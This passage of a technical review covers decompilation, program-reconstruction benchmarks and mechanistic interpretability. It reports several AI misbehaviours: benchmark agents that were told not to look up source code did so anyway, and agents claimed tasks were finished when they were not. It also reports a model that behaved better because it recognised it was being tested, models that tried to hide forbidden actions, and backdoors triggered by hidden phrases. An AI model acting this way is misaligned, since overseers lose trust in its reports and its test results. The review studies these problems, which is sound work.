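| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2, from instructions | 41% | 28% |
| Nova, from instructions | 11% | 3% |

LLM4Decompile's code compiled most often. But every model that refined a decompiler's output matched the original less often than the decompiler alone. Ghidra's code was nearly always right when it compiled, while LLM4Decompile's compiled code was wrong almost a third of the time.

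Ghidra and LLM4Decompile often failed on different functions. Both matched on 137, only Ghidra on 77, and only LLM4Decompile on 42. Someone who always picked the right version would have a match for 88% of the functions, but choosing among attempts is the same problem that SRE-Bench left open.

These figures probably make all the tools look better than they are. The fuzzer's inputs reached 82% of the branches in the GitHub functions on average, so some of the code that "matched" may be wrong in the branches they missed. But Liu and colleagues mostly tested specialised translators. None of the tools was an agent with a debugger and access to the whole program, and the strongest general model among them, GLM-5.2, did not fully solve a single binary in SRE-Bench. The study therefore doesn't measure how often an agent like GPT-6 Astra makes such mistakes, but it does show that checking whether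 code compiles and passes a few tests is a poor way to find them.

### Why models fill the gaps

When Ghidra cannot determine a data type, it writes a placeholder such as undefined4, which means four bytes of unknown type. Placeholders often stop the code from compiling, but they also show the analyst exactly which types are unknown. To produce clean C, a model has to fill in a specific type, and if the binary doesn't contain that information, the type is a guess.

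Liu and colleagues searched the models' output for types, data fields and function calls that appeared in neither the original source nor the decompiler's version. Among the GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with such an addition behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without one. The additions may not have caused the errors, since difficult functions may be more prone to both. Many of the additions were harmless-looking substitutions. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, only 12% of the new names referred to something that did not exist. DeGPT, which edits the decompiler's code in place and removed only 16% of its placeholders and artificial names, stayed closest to Ghidra's results.

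Training encourages the guessing. LLM4Decompile learned to predict the original source text one token at a time, which rewards it for resembling the source. SK2Decompile also received a reward for recovering a function's structure, which works like this:

- 0 if the recovered structure does not compile;
- 1 + (placeholder names found in both versions ÷ placeholder names found in either) if it does.

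Any structure that compiles earns between 1 and 2 points, whatever it computes. A second phase of training rewards similar names. Neither phase runs the function to check its output.

### Flaws that vanish in translation

A reconstruction that accidentally fixes a bug may be welcome to someone who wants to replace an old program, but it can be disastrous for a security analyst who is looking for that bug.

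Liu and colleagues tested whether decompiled code still crashes on inputs that crash the original. They used 287 functions with publicly disclosed security flaws, from 94 open-source projects, each with an input known to cause a crash. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of the functions, and in 25 of those the crash disappeared. With GLM-5.2, working from the processor's instructions, it disappeared in 11 of 66. It never disappeared with Ghidra, although Ghidra's code compiled for only 30% of the functions.

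One small wrong guess in the reconstruction can hide a security flaw. The flaw might depend on a number being stored in two bytes, and the model might choose a type with four. Or the model might add a check on the length of the input that the original programmer forgot. An analyst who searches the recovered code won't find the flaw and may declare a vulnerable program safe.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

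ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild programs that they can run but not read, shows how agents judge their own work. An agent can run the original as often as it likes and compare the results with those of its own program. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs in the first evaluation, in May 2026, the agent itself decided that it had finished, but none of the resulting programs passed all the hidden tests.

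Some models barely examined the programs. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per program, at an average cost of $0.33, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the nine models, cost $3.81 per program. But running more commands and spending more did not guarantee a better result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a median of 868 commands and cost $27.09 per program, yet did worse than Opus 4.7.

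The quality of the hidden tests matters as much as their number. An AI agent with access to the original source code wrote them and added more to reach lines that earlier tests had missed. Without quality checks, a dummy program that did nothing useful would have passed 18.5% of the tests on average. Stricter rules cut this to 3.7%, and the researchers then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed. On a sample of 100 programs, the finished tests ran an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. For FFmpeg, a large video-processing program, they ran only 46.7%, so a reconstruction could get the behavior of the remaining lines wrong without losing points.

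The tests also don't measure speed or memory use, so a replacement could pass them all and still be thousands of times slower than the original.

Yang and colleagues warn that passing 95% of the tests doesn't reliably mean that 95% of a program works, and that even a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a redesign with 50 tasks, tries to reduce this distortion. It has five models write tests for each program in up to 15 separate attempts, then removes redundant tests so that an agent doesn't earn the same credit several times.

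Scores have risen slowly since the first evaluation. Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, announced the first complete success on 12 May, six days after the paper's date. GPT-5.5 passed every test for one program at two effort settings, writing it in C at one and in Python at the other. That program was 0.5% of the total on the leaderboard that Yang and colleagues maintain, where GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of programs. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had apparently reached 7%, or 14 programs, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), which ranked it third of 66 models.

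That is far below the scores on SRE-Bench, but the two tests differ. An SRE-Bench agent can take the program apart and has only six tasks, whereas a ProgramBench agent has to reproduce hundreds or thousands of details from the outside. However, *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026), a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI can recreate entire programs without access to their source code.

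ProgramBench agents normally work without the internet, which keeps them from looking up the original source. When the researchers allowed access but told the models not to cheat, AI judges flagged 20–36% of the attempts by the three stronger models, mostly for looking up that source. A program copied from its public source may be correct, but the agent has not reverse engineered anything. The nine judges disagreed about those models on 40–57% of programs.

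### What better evidence costs

Differential testing takes little computer time. Liu and colleagues allowed the fuzzer ten minutes for each GitHub or vulnerable function, so testing all 578 one at a time would take at most about four days. Longer runs did not reach any more code.

Preparing the tests can take more work, because the fuzzer needs a driver, a small program that calls the function with suitable inputs. Liu and colleagues generated almost all their drivers from the original source code, which an analyst normally doesn't have. An analyst with only the binary can still run the original, but must first work out what kind of data each function expects. Some functions also give different results from run to run, for instance because they depend on the clock or on where data is in memory. The researchers reran the GitHub and vulnerable functions four times and counted a difference only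 if it kept appearing.

Recompiling to identical bytes is much stronger evidence. If the recovered *DX-Ball* function compiles to the same machine code as the original, the processor will do the same thing, and the 3,205 test cases are unnecessary. But this check requires the right compiler, version and settings, and every correct reconstruction that compiles differently fails it.

Formal equivalence checking can accept those as well. A tool translates both functions into logical formulas, and a program called a solver searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. The outputs of late_fee and the faulty version with `days >= 30` differ only at 30, where late_fee returns 300 and the faulty version returns 500, so the solver reports 30 as a counterexample. If the copy had been right, the solver would have proved that no counterexample exists among all 4.3 billion inputs, without testing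 them one by one. The solver could also easily find the one differing value in the earlier example if the program simply compared its input with that value.

The difficulty grows quickly with program size. Thirty independent if-statements in a row create 2³⁰ possible routes, more than a billion. Solvers have ways to avoid searching every route separately, but these do not always work. Loops are harder still because they may have no fixed limit. Many tools check only a chosen number of iterations, and their proofs hold only for that many. The tool also needs an accurate description of everything the program uses, including memory, files and the network. No tool can settle the question for every pair of programs.

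A back door behind a hashed password will usually defeat both the solver and the fuzzer, because finding the input that opens it would mean breaking the hash. But someone who reads the code may spot the back door in minutes, because the program has to contain the comparison and the instructions that follow a match. The reader can see what those instructions do without learning the password.

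## Recovering an algorithm from a model's weights

A neural network can have a back door too. If a model behaves differently when its input contains a secret phrase, something in its weights must detect that phrase, but the weights contain no if-statements. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out, from a network's weights and activations, what procedure the network has learned. They have turned some very small networks into a few lines of code. For large language models, they can explain parts of the behaviour, often for only one prompt at a time.

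Recovering an algorithm from weights follows the three steps that Sharkey and colleagues find in all reverse engineering. Researchers split the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions, usually by intervening on the network. If they think a part carries certain information, they delete that part, or replace its value with the one it had for a different input, and check whether the network's output changes as the description predicts. If it doesn't, they revise the description or split the network differently.

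Researchers can also start with a concept, such as whether a statement is true, and look for parts of the model that correspond to it. This is often quicker, but they find only the concepts they thought to look for.

### Addition on a clock face

One of the best-known successes comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which studied a one-layer transformer trained to do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The modulus was 113, so the numbers ran from 0 to 112, and 100 + 20 = 120 became 7. A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead turned the numbers into angles, so looking for a familiar method would not have revealed how it worked.

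With a modulus of 7, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. Adding angles wraps around automatically because a full turn brings a point back to where it started.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the point's coordinates on the circle, and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

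cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 3 and 6 this gives (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) ≈ −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(2π(9 − c)/7), which is higher the closer c lies to the sum on the circle:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

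The right answer, 2, scores 0.38 higher than the next-best answers. With a modulus of 113 the lead would be less than 0.002, and a tiny error could change the result. The network avoids this by adding up the scores from circles that turn at five different speeds. Suppose we add a second circle to the example, and it moves two sevenths of a turn per step. On that circle 2 scores 1.00 again, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score −0.22. The totals are 2.00 for the right answer and 0.40 for its neighbours, so the lead grows to 1.60.

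Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's activations. The network failed when they removed the parts that corresponded to those five speeds, but removing other speeds did no harm. This result would be unexpected if the network had merely memorised a table of sums.

The researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute, and the whole network had a single task. Both facts helped them recover the algorithm, but neither is true of a language model.

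### More features than neurons

Larger networks are difficult even to split into parts, because many neurons respond to more than one kind of input. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by encoding each feature as a direction in the combined activity of many neurons.

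Two neurons can handle three features like this. Suppose a network has to keep track of whether a text is about cats, taxes or rain, and represents each subject by a pair of activations:

- cats: (1, 0)
- taxes: (−0.5, 0.87)
- rain: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first neuron's activation goes up for cats and down for taxes and rain, so the neuron responds to all three subjects. Later layers can still separate the subjects. To compute a score for taxes, they multiply each current activation by the matching number in the taxes pair and add the results. A text about taxes scores 1 for taxes and about −0.5 for cats and for rain, and a ReLU turns the negative scores into zeros.

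This goes wrong when subjects occur together. A text about cats and taxes produces (0.5, 0.87), which scores only 0.5 for each. A text about all three produces (0, 0), the same as a text about none of them. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are active at once. That is plausible for language, since most sentences are about only a few subjects.

### Sparse dictionaries

If superposition is the problem, researchers need a way to find the directions, and the most popular is a sparse dictionary. They run a lot of text through the model, record the activations at one layer, and train a small second network, usually a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce them. The second network has a very wide middle layer but can use only a few of that layer's units at a time. In the example above, three units would be enough, one for each subject, and a text about taxes would activate one of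 them. Each unit's direction is a candidate feature. People, or increasingly other language models, then describe the feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Many of the features make sense, but the dictionaries leave a lot out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 and replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Part of the error is systematic, which suggests that the dictionary misses more than noise.

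A larger dictionary reduces the error, but a dictionary with one entry for every example in the data would just be a list of the inputs, and nobody would learn anything from it.

The features can also mislead in ways that are hard to notice. A feature for cats may split into separate ones for Siamese, Persian and Maine Coon cats as the dictionary grows, which is fairly harmless. In a worse case, a feature appears to mean "begins with e" but stays off for "elephant", because a separate elephant feature activates instead. A researcher who checks twenty words will probably miss the exception and confirm the wrong description, just as a tester could miss the error in the decompiled function that was wrong only on day 30.

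A dictionary's contents also depend on the text used to build it. Dictionaries built from general web text usually had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those built from chat conversations did. If the features were the network's basic parts, as researchers first hoped, the choice of text should matter less.

The most basic limitation is that a dictionary describes a model's activations, not how its weights compute them. It can show that a "taxes" feature is active at one layer and a "deadline" feature at the next, but working out how the first produced the second takes further analysis.

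In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that much of this effort was unnecessary. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now considers that a misreading, because no later part of the network uses the combination. In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

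According to the essay, most of the apparent confusion in what neurons detect arises because they pick up new patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then expanded to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might have thought the combination was arbitrary.

If the estimate is right, the splitting step is much easier than most researchers have assumed. But Cammarata presents it as a preliminary figure in an informal essay, and the percentages depend on how strong an activation must be to count and how broadly "one job" is defined. The estimate also covers only the first two steps, and a list of correctly labelled neurons would not be enough to predict what the model will write.

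### Compiling a program into weights

The clearest proof that someone has recovered a network's algorithm would be a program that does what the network does. To test a method for producing such programs, researchers need networks whose programs they already know. Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) is a compiler that makes these networks by turning programs into transformer weights.

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what a transformer can do. A "select" operation chooses which positions in a text to look at, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and element-wise operations transform the result at each position. The first Tracr examples included counting tokens, sorting, and checking brackets. Tracr has no success rate in the usual sense, because the compiled network implements its program by design.

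Several groups have recovered RASP programs from networks made by the Tracr compiler. This is a useful first test, but an easy one, because Tracr gives each variable its own place in the weights, and nothing in training requires that layout. A method that works perfectly on Tracr networks might fail on a trained network that does the same job.

### From small trained networks to Python

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) built an automatic pipeline called MIPS that works on trained networks. They used recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and carry numbers forward as memory. For each of 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers or reporting the largest number so far, they searched for the smallest network that got every test case right. Sixteen tasks required only one number in memory, and the most demanding required 81.

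In the network that adds two binary numbers, the memory only ever falls into four tight clusters. Four clusters can stand for two yes-or-no values, which turn out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry. MIPS makes a table of what the network does in each state with each input, then looks for the shortest formulas that fit the table. With more helpful names than MIPS gave them, they are:

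```
digit = carry ^ s ^ t
carry = carry + s + t > 1
```

Here s and t are the next digits of the two numbers, starting from the right, and ^ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 3 and 1, which are 11 and 01 in binary, the program first adds 1 and 1, writes 0 and carries 1. It then adds 1, 0 and the carry, writes 0 and carries 1 again, and finally writes that 1. The result is 100, or 4. This is the carrying method children learn at school, and MIPS recovered it from the weights without any examples of human code.

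The researchers then used a verification tool called Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, which might still make mistakes on numbers much longer than those in its tests if small errors build up in its memory.

Many sets of weights can compute the same function, so MIPS also converts the weights to a standard form before it looks for formulas. Without this step, the program it recovered for adding the last five numbers started with values such as 198, −11 and 483, and updated its variables with lines like b − c − d − e + x + 480. With this step, the program stored five numbers and added them. Both programs gave the right answers, but a reader would learn little from the first.

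MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks. It succeeded on sums, differences, delays and some simple physics simulations, but failed on the minimum and maximum, on majority votes, and on addition in bases 3 to 7. It handled running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8, which are close relatives of the task that Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out by hand. Sometimes noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and MIPS then missed a formula that a person could still have spotted. Other networks, such as those for majority votes, stored information as continuous quantities, whereas MIPS assumes a limited number of separate states.

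The 62 tasks were also a favourable selection, because Michaud and colleagues had dropped any task that the networks failed to learn perfectly.

For comparison, GPT-4 Turbo had to write a program for each task from example inputs and outputs, without the weights. It solved 30 tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 Turbo dates from early 2024, and current models would probably solve more. For tasks this small, guessing the rule from examples is competitive with reading the weights. Reading the weights is more useful when a network does something the available examples don't reveal.

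### Decompiling transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) studied transformers, the architecture behind language models, which brings their work a step closer to the systems people use. They trained small GPT-2-style transformers, with up to four layers, by standard methods, and then reversed the compiler's job by translating the trained models into RASP programs.

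The pipeline first rewrites the transformer as a RASP program, with a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers. If one normalising step in the transformer behaves linearly, the program does exactly what the network does. But the program is unreadable, because the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer model produced a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model produced one of 16,201,616 lines.

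The second stage deletes whatever it can without changing the answers. It also tries to replace learned tables of numbers with named operations, such as "the previous position" or "the same token". The pipeline unfolds and prunes the program bit by bit to avoid writing out millions of lines. For the letter-counting task, both models shrank to equivalent three-line programs. The program averages over all positions to get each letter's share, then picks the letter with the largest share. Given "abbab", it gets 0.4 for a and 0.6 for b, so it answers b.

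The program recovered from a network that checks nested brackets is cleverer. Brackets may be nested at most four deep, so the network needs the number of unclosed brackets, but averaging gives it only each symbol's share of the text. It therefore compares the brackets' shares with that of the marker at the start of the text, which always occurs exactly once. The network allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share. After two opening brackets, those brackets make up 2/3 of the text and the marker 1/3. Since 2/3 is less than 4/3, the network allows a third. After four, both sides of the comparison are 4/5, so it rules out a fifth.

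Whether decompilation worked depended heavily on how well the network had learned its task. Huang and colleagues trained the models on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150:

| Tasks | Model coped with longer inputs | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 of 8 |
| Algorithms | No | 0 of 3 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | Yes | 9 of 14 |
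| Formal languages | No | 0 of 3 |

A decompilation counted as successful if the program matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. This standard is looser than those for ordinary software, where a function that is wrong 1% of the time is a failure. The recovered programs are therefore better evidence of a network's main method than of everything it does.

Huang and colleagues see the failures as informative, because a network that handles only familiar lengths may rely on many special cases rather than a short program. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, but a failed search can't prove that no short program exists, and the method also failed on five languages that the models had learned well. They acknowledge that the method may miss a short program when the normalising step isn't close enough to linear, and that step caused the failure in one of the bracket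 models.

The method works best on networks that already behave well and returns nothing for those most likely to fail unexpectedly. This makes it less useful for inspecting unreliable networks.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied. The model may still contain such programs for particular tasks. Their program for copying a string looks for an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and outputs the symbol that followed it. Researchers have found attention heads that do this, called induction heads, in real language models.

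### Tracing one answer through a large model

The most detailed accounts of large models have come from attribution graphs, which don't amount to a complete program. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They replaced the model's neurons with features from a kind of sparse dictionary, then graphed which features influenced which others as the model produced one particular answer.

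In one test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check whether the model had instead memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, they replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

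Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total, another computed the final digit, 5, from 6 and 9, and together they produced 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which is how people usually add but doesn't match the mechanism in the graph. Investigators therefore can't simply accept a model's explanation of how it works.

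The researchers estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They wrote that even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also judged for themselves which explanations were satisfying, so their estimate isn't comparable with the success rates of MIPS or the RASP pipeline, which a computer can check.

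An attribution graph also explains only a single answer. The Dallas graph doesn't show what the model will do with a question about rivers, or even with the same question in a longer text. Huang and colleagues criticize circuits in general for this, since a circuit is usually tied to a particular length and form of input, while a program covers all of them. Ruling out a back door would require an explanation that holds for prompts nobody has tried.

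### Training networks to be easier to read

The difficulty might be partly avoidable. Researchers normally train a model only for performance and try to understand the result afterwards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained transformers in which the great majority of weights were zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron was connected to only a few others and was less able to mix unrelated jobs.

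The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining circuit was about 16 times smaller than the corresponding one in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. A person can follow the whole process in the quotation-mark circuit. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head later copies that information to the end of the text.

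A weight-sparse model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far short of the size of Kimi K3. The method also produces a new, readable model rather than making an existing one readable. The OpenAI team proposed building sparse models linked to an existing dense model to help explain it, but their main results come from models that were sparse from the start.

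### Several explanations for one network

A deeper objection is that even a successful method may find only one of many explanations that fit the same network. Different networks can also solve one task in different ways, but that isn't a problem for reverse engineering, because each network has its own correct explanation. For example, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks trained on modular addition use a procedure based on averaging the two points on the circle, instead of adding angles as described above.

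For example, the two-neuron network that computes absolute values adds the outputs of neurons A and B in its second layer. Someone who had seen only the activations might say that the second layer picks the larger output. For any input, at least one neuron outputs zero, so the larger output always equals the sum, and testing more inputs can't show which explanation is right. Deleting B doesn't help, because under both explanations the network would then return 0 for negative inputs.

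A researcher can tell the explanations apart by forcing both neurons on at once. If A is set to 3 and B to 5, the network returns 8, while the wrong explanation predicts 5. The network never gets into that state by itself, so the wrong explanation still predicts its normal behaviour perfectly.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Méloux and others that, in general, one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms. This holds whether researchers start with the network's parts or with a hypothesis about its method. A match between a proposed algorithm and a network therefore doesn't prove that the network uses that algorithm.

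More interventions can eliminate some of the candidates, as they did here. But interventions can be hard to interpret in large models. When a researcher removes one part, others may compensate, so the output barely changes and the removed part looks irrelevant even though it matters.

Sun and Toneva suggest asking the easier question of whether two models work the same way, without having to identify how. They make copies of each model, changing only parts that don't affect the task, and compare the copies' internal representations. If the representations don't reveal which model a copy came from, the two models score close to 1.

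They tried this on transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. The researchers had built in six known methods, four that sort the numbers and two that count them, and made 100 versions of each. Different sorting methods scored an average of 0.43 against each other and 0.01 against the counting methods. Another test used real language models, which had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Of the GPT-2 and Pythia families, one scored 0.92 within itself and the other 0.73, while the score between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies of their circuits.

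If a small model works like a large one, researchers could study the small one instead. The method reduces the need for a unique explanation, but to make the altered copies, researchers must already know which parts of each model matter for the task.

How much the objection matters depends on what the explanation is for. Several explanations may be good enough for predicting or controlling the network, and an engineer who wants to correct one kind of mistake can use any of them. It is harder to be sure that a model has no hidden behaviour, because explanations that agree on every tested input may disagree on an untested one that triggers it.

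### Whether full reverse engineering is still the aim

Two of the leading teams have moved away from complete reverse engineering. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped pursuing this goal and would concentrate on practical safety problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including their own.

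Sparse dictionaries were a large part of the disappointment. The team had spent much of 2024 improving them, mostly by measuring how accurately they reproduced a model's activations, but nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. When the team tried the dictionaries on practical tasks, the results were mixed. Detectors built from a few dictionary features mostly did no better on unfamiliar data than ordinary ones, though the team had expected them to. The dictionaries were good at finding things nobody was looking for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda said that much simpler methods worked better than dictionaries when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

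The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time in safety tests, partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about a test and one about a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. Misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the original result was misleading, even though the researchers had no full account of how the model recognised tests.

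Nanda, Engels and colleagues also list reasons to expect that a full account will stay out of reach. Features can spread across several layers, dictionaries still leave large errors, and models now work through long chains of reasoning and tool use, so the algorithm no longer fits within a single pass through the network. Models designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough for the most advanced systems. The team still regards the ambitious work as one bet among several, and wants researchers to judge it by what it lets them do.

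Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but had shifted over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems, and inspecting its activations becomes more important. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to do such things, and a partial explanation may be enough.

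These decisions are evidence about the teams' priorities as well as the approach's feasibility. A team that expects very powerful AI within a few years may drop a project that would succeed in twenty. Some researchers still pursue the approach. *Reverse engineering*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on it full-time.

Cammarata is the most optimistic of the researchers discussed here. If neurons are already meaningful, researchers can study networks without first building a dictionary, and can use AI agents to run far more experiments than people could. Michaud and colleagues had already asked in 2024 whether methods that depended on human effort could ever scale to larger models. A model with trillions of parameters has too many parts for people to label and test by hand, even if each part is simple.

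## AI agents that explain other models

Large models have so many parts that researchers have begun using other models to interpret them. The first of these interpreting models only labeled data that people had collected. Newer agents design experiments, run them, and revise their hypotheses when the results contradict them. They do the routine work well, but their conclusions are hard to verify because nobody has a known correct explanation of a large model to compare them with.

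### Labelling neurons

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which also scores the labels without human judges. GPT-4 reads passages that show how strongly the neuron activated on each word, and suggests what the neuron responds to. Then GPT-4 is given only the label and some text, and predicts the activation on each word. The label's score depends on how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real activations.

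Suppose a neuron responds to two of five words, and GPT-4 considers two labels for it:

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "lateness" | Predicted from "money owed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| train | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| overdue | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fine | 7 | 0 | 9 |

Both labels fit the strongest activation, on "overdue", but the correlation between predicted and real activations is 0.22 for "lateness" and more than 0.99 for "money owed". A person who looked only at the top example could easily have picked the wrong label.

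OpenAI reported that GPT-4's explanations of neurons were worse than those written by people. The scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neuron responded. Later agents run much the same process repeatedly.

Researchers at MIT tested this kind of agent in 2023 with FIND, a benchmark of functions they had written themselves, so the correct answers were known. Some of the functions imitate parts of neural networks. An agent can run a function on any input and must then describe what the function does. The agents failed to describe nearly half of the functions accurately. They often got the general behaviour right but missed an exception in one small range of inputs.

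MIT's next system, MAIA, explained parts of image models. It could generate and edit pictures to test a possible explanation. If a neuron seemed to detect dogs, for example, MAIA could remove the dog's lead from a photo and see whether the neuron still responded.

### An agent that revises its labels

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a similar agent for language models. They tested it mainly on features from sparse dictionaries for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. To explain a feature, the agent works like this:

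1. It starts with one or more possible labels, usually based on the texts that activate the feature most.
2. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, and runs them all through the model.
3. It scores the label in seven ways. One test is whether a language model that has read the label can pick out the activating texts from a shuffled set. Another is how far apart the activations of the two groups are.
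4. It ranks the labels on each measure, averages the ranks, and looks at where the best ones did badly.
5. It writes new labels to fix those weaknesses, and repeats the process until the results settle or it runs out of attempts.

The first label for one feature described "knowledge and understanding expressions" in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French, which the label didn't mention. For another feature, the labels "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" did about equally well. The agent reported that this feature probably had more than one meaning, which is more useful than giving one label with confidence.

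The main result compares the first label with up to four revisions:

| Model running the agent | Features | First label ranked best | A revision ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves the labels, but there are four revisions and only one first label. If all five were equally good and the winner were random, a revision would win 80% of the time. Gemini's result is almost exactly that, and GPT-4o mini's is well below it. The right baseline is uncertain because the revisions resemble each other and are not four independent chances. Comparing the first label directly with the last would be fairer. The detailed results allow roughly that comparison, and in four of the five runs the first label ranked best at least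 as often as the fourth revision did. The win rates therefore don't show that revision usually helps, although it did in the French example.

A second part of the system looks for features worth explaining. To find features for Spanish, for example, a user supplies prompts in Spanish and in other languages. The agent records every feature's activation on every prompt and tests which features are significantly more active on the Spanish ones. A language model then screens the candidates and keeps 0.2–4.0% of them. The features it kept for five language families, and for code, mathematics and harmful content, were all more active on matching prompts than on random ones.

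The agent also worked without a dictionary. In one of the weight-sparse transformers that OpenAI trained to be readable, it found neurons that the company's researchers had already identified by hand.

### Asking questions about activations

Researchers can also train a model to read activations directly, instead of having an agent run experiments. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of a language model to answer questions about the original's activations in ordinary English. A user can give this copy, the oracle, activations from a conversation and ask, "What is the assistant's goal?"

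The oracle's prompt contains question marks as placeholders. After the second layer, the researchers add one of the original model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars mean length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If v is (0, 20), the formula shrinks v from length 20 to 5 without changing its direction, then adds it to h, which gives (3, 9). This lets the oracle read activations from different layers, even though their sizes vary a lot.

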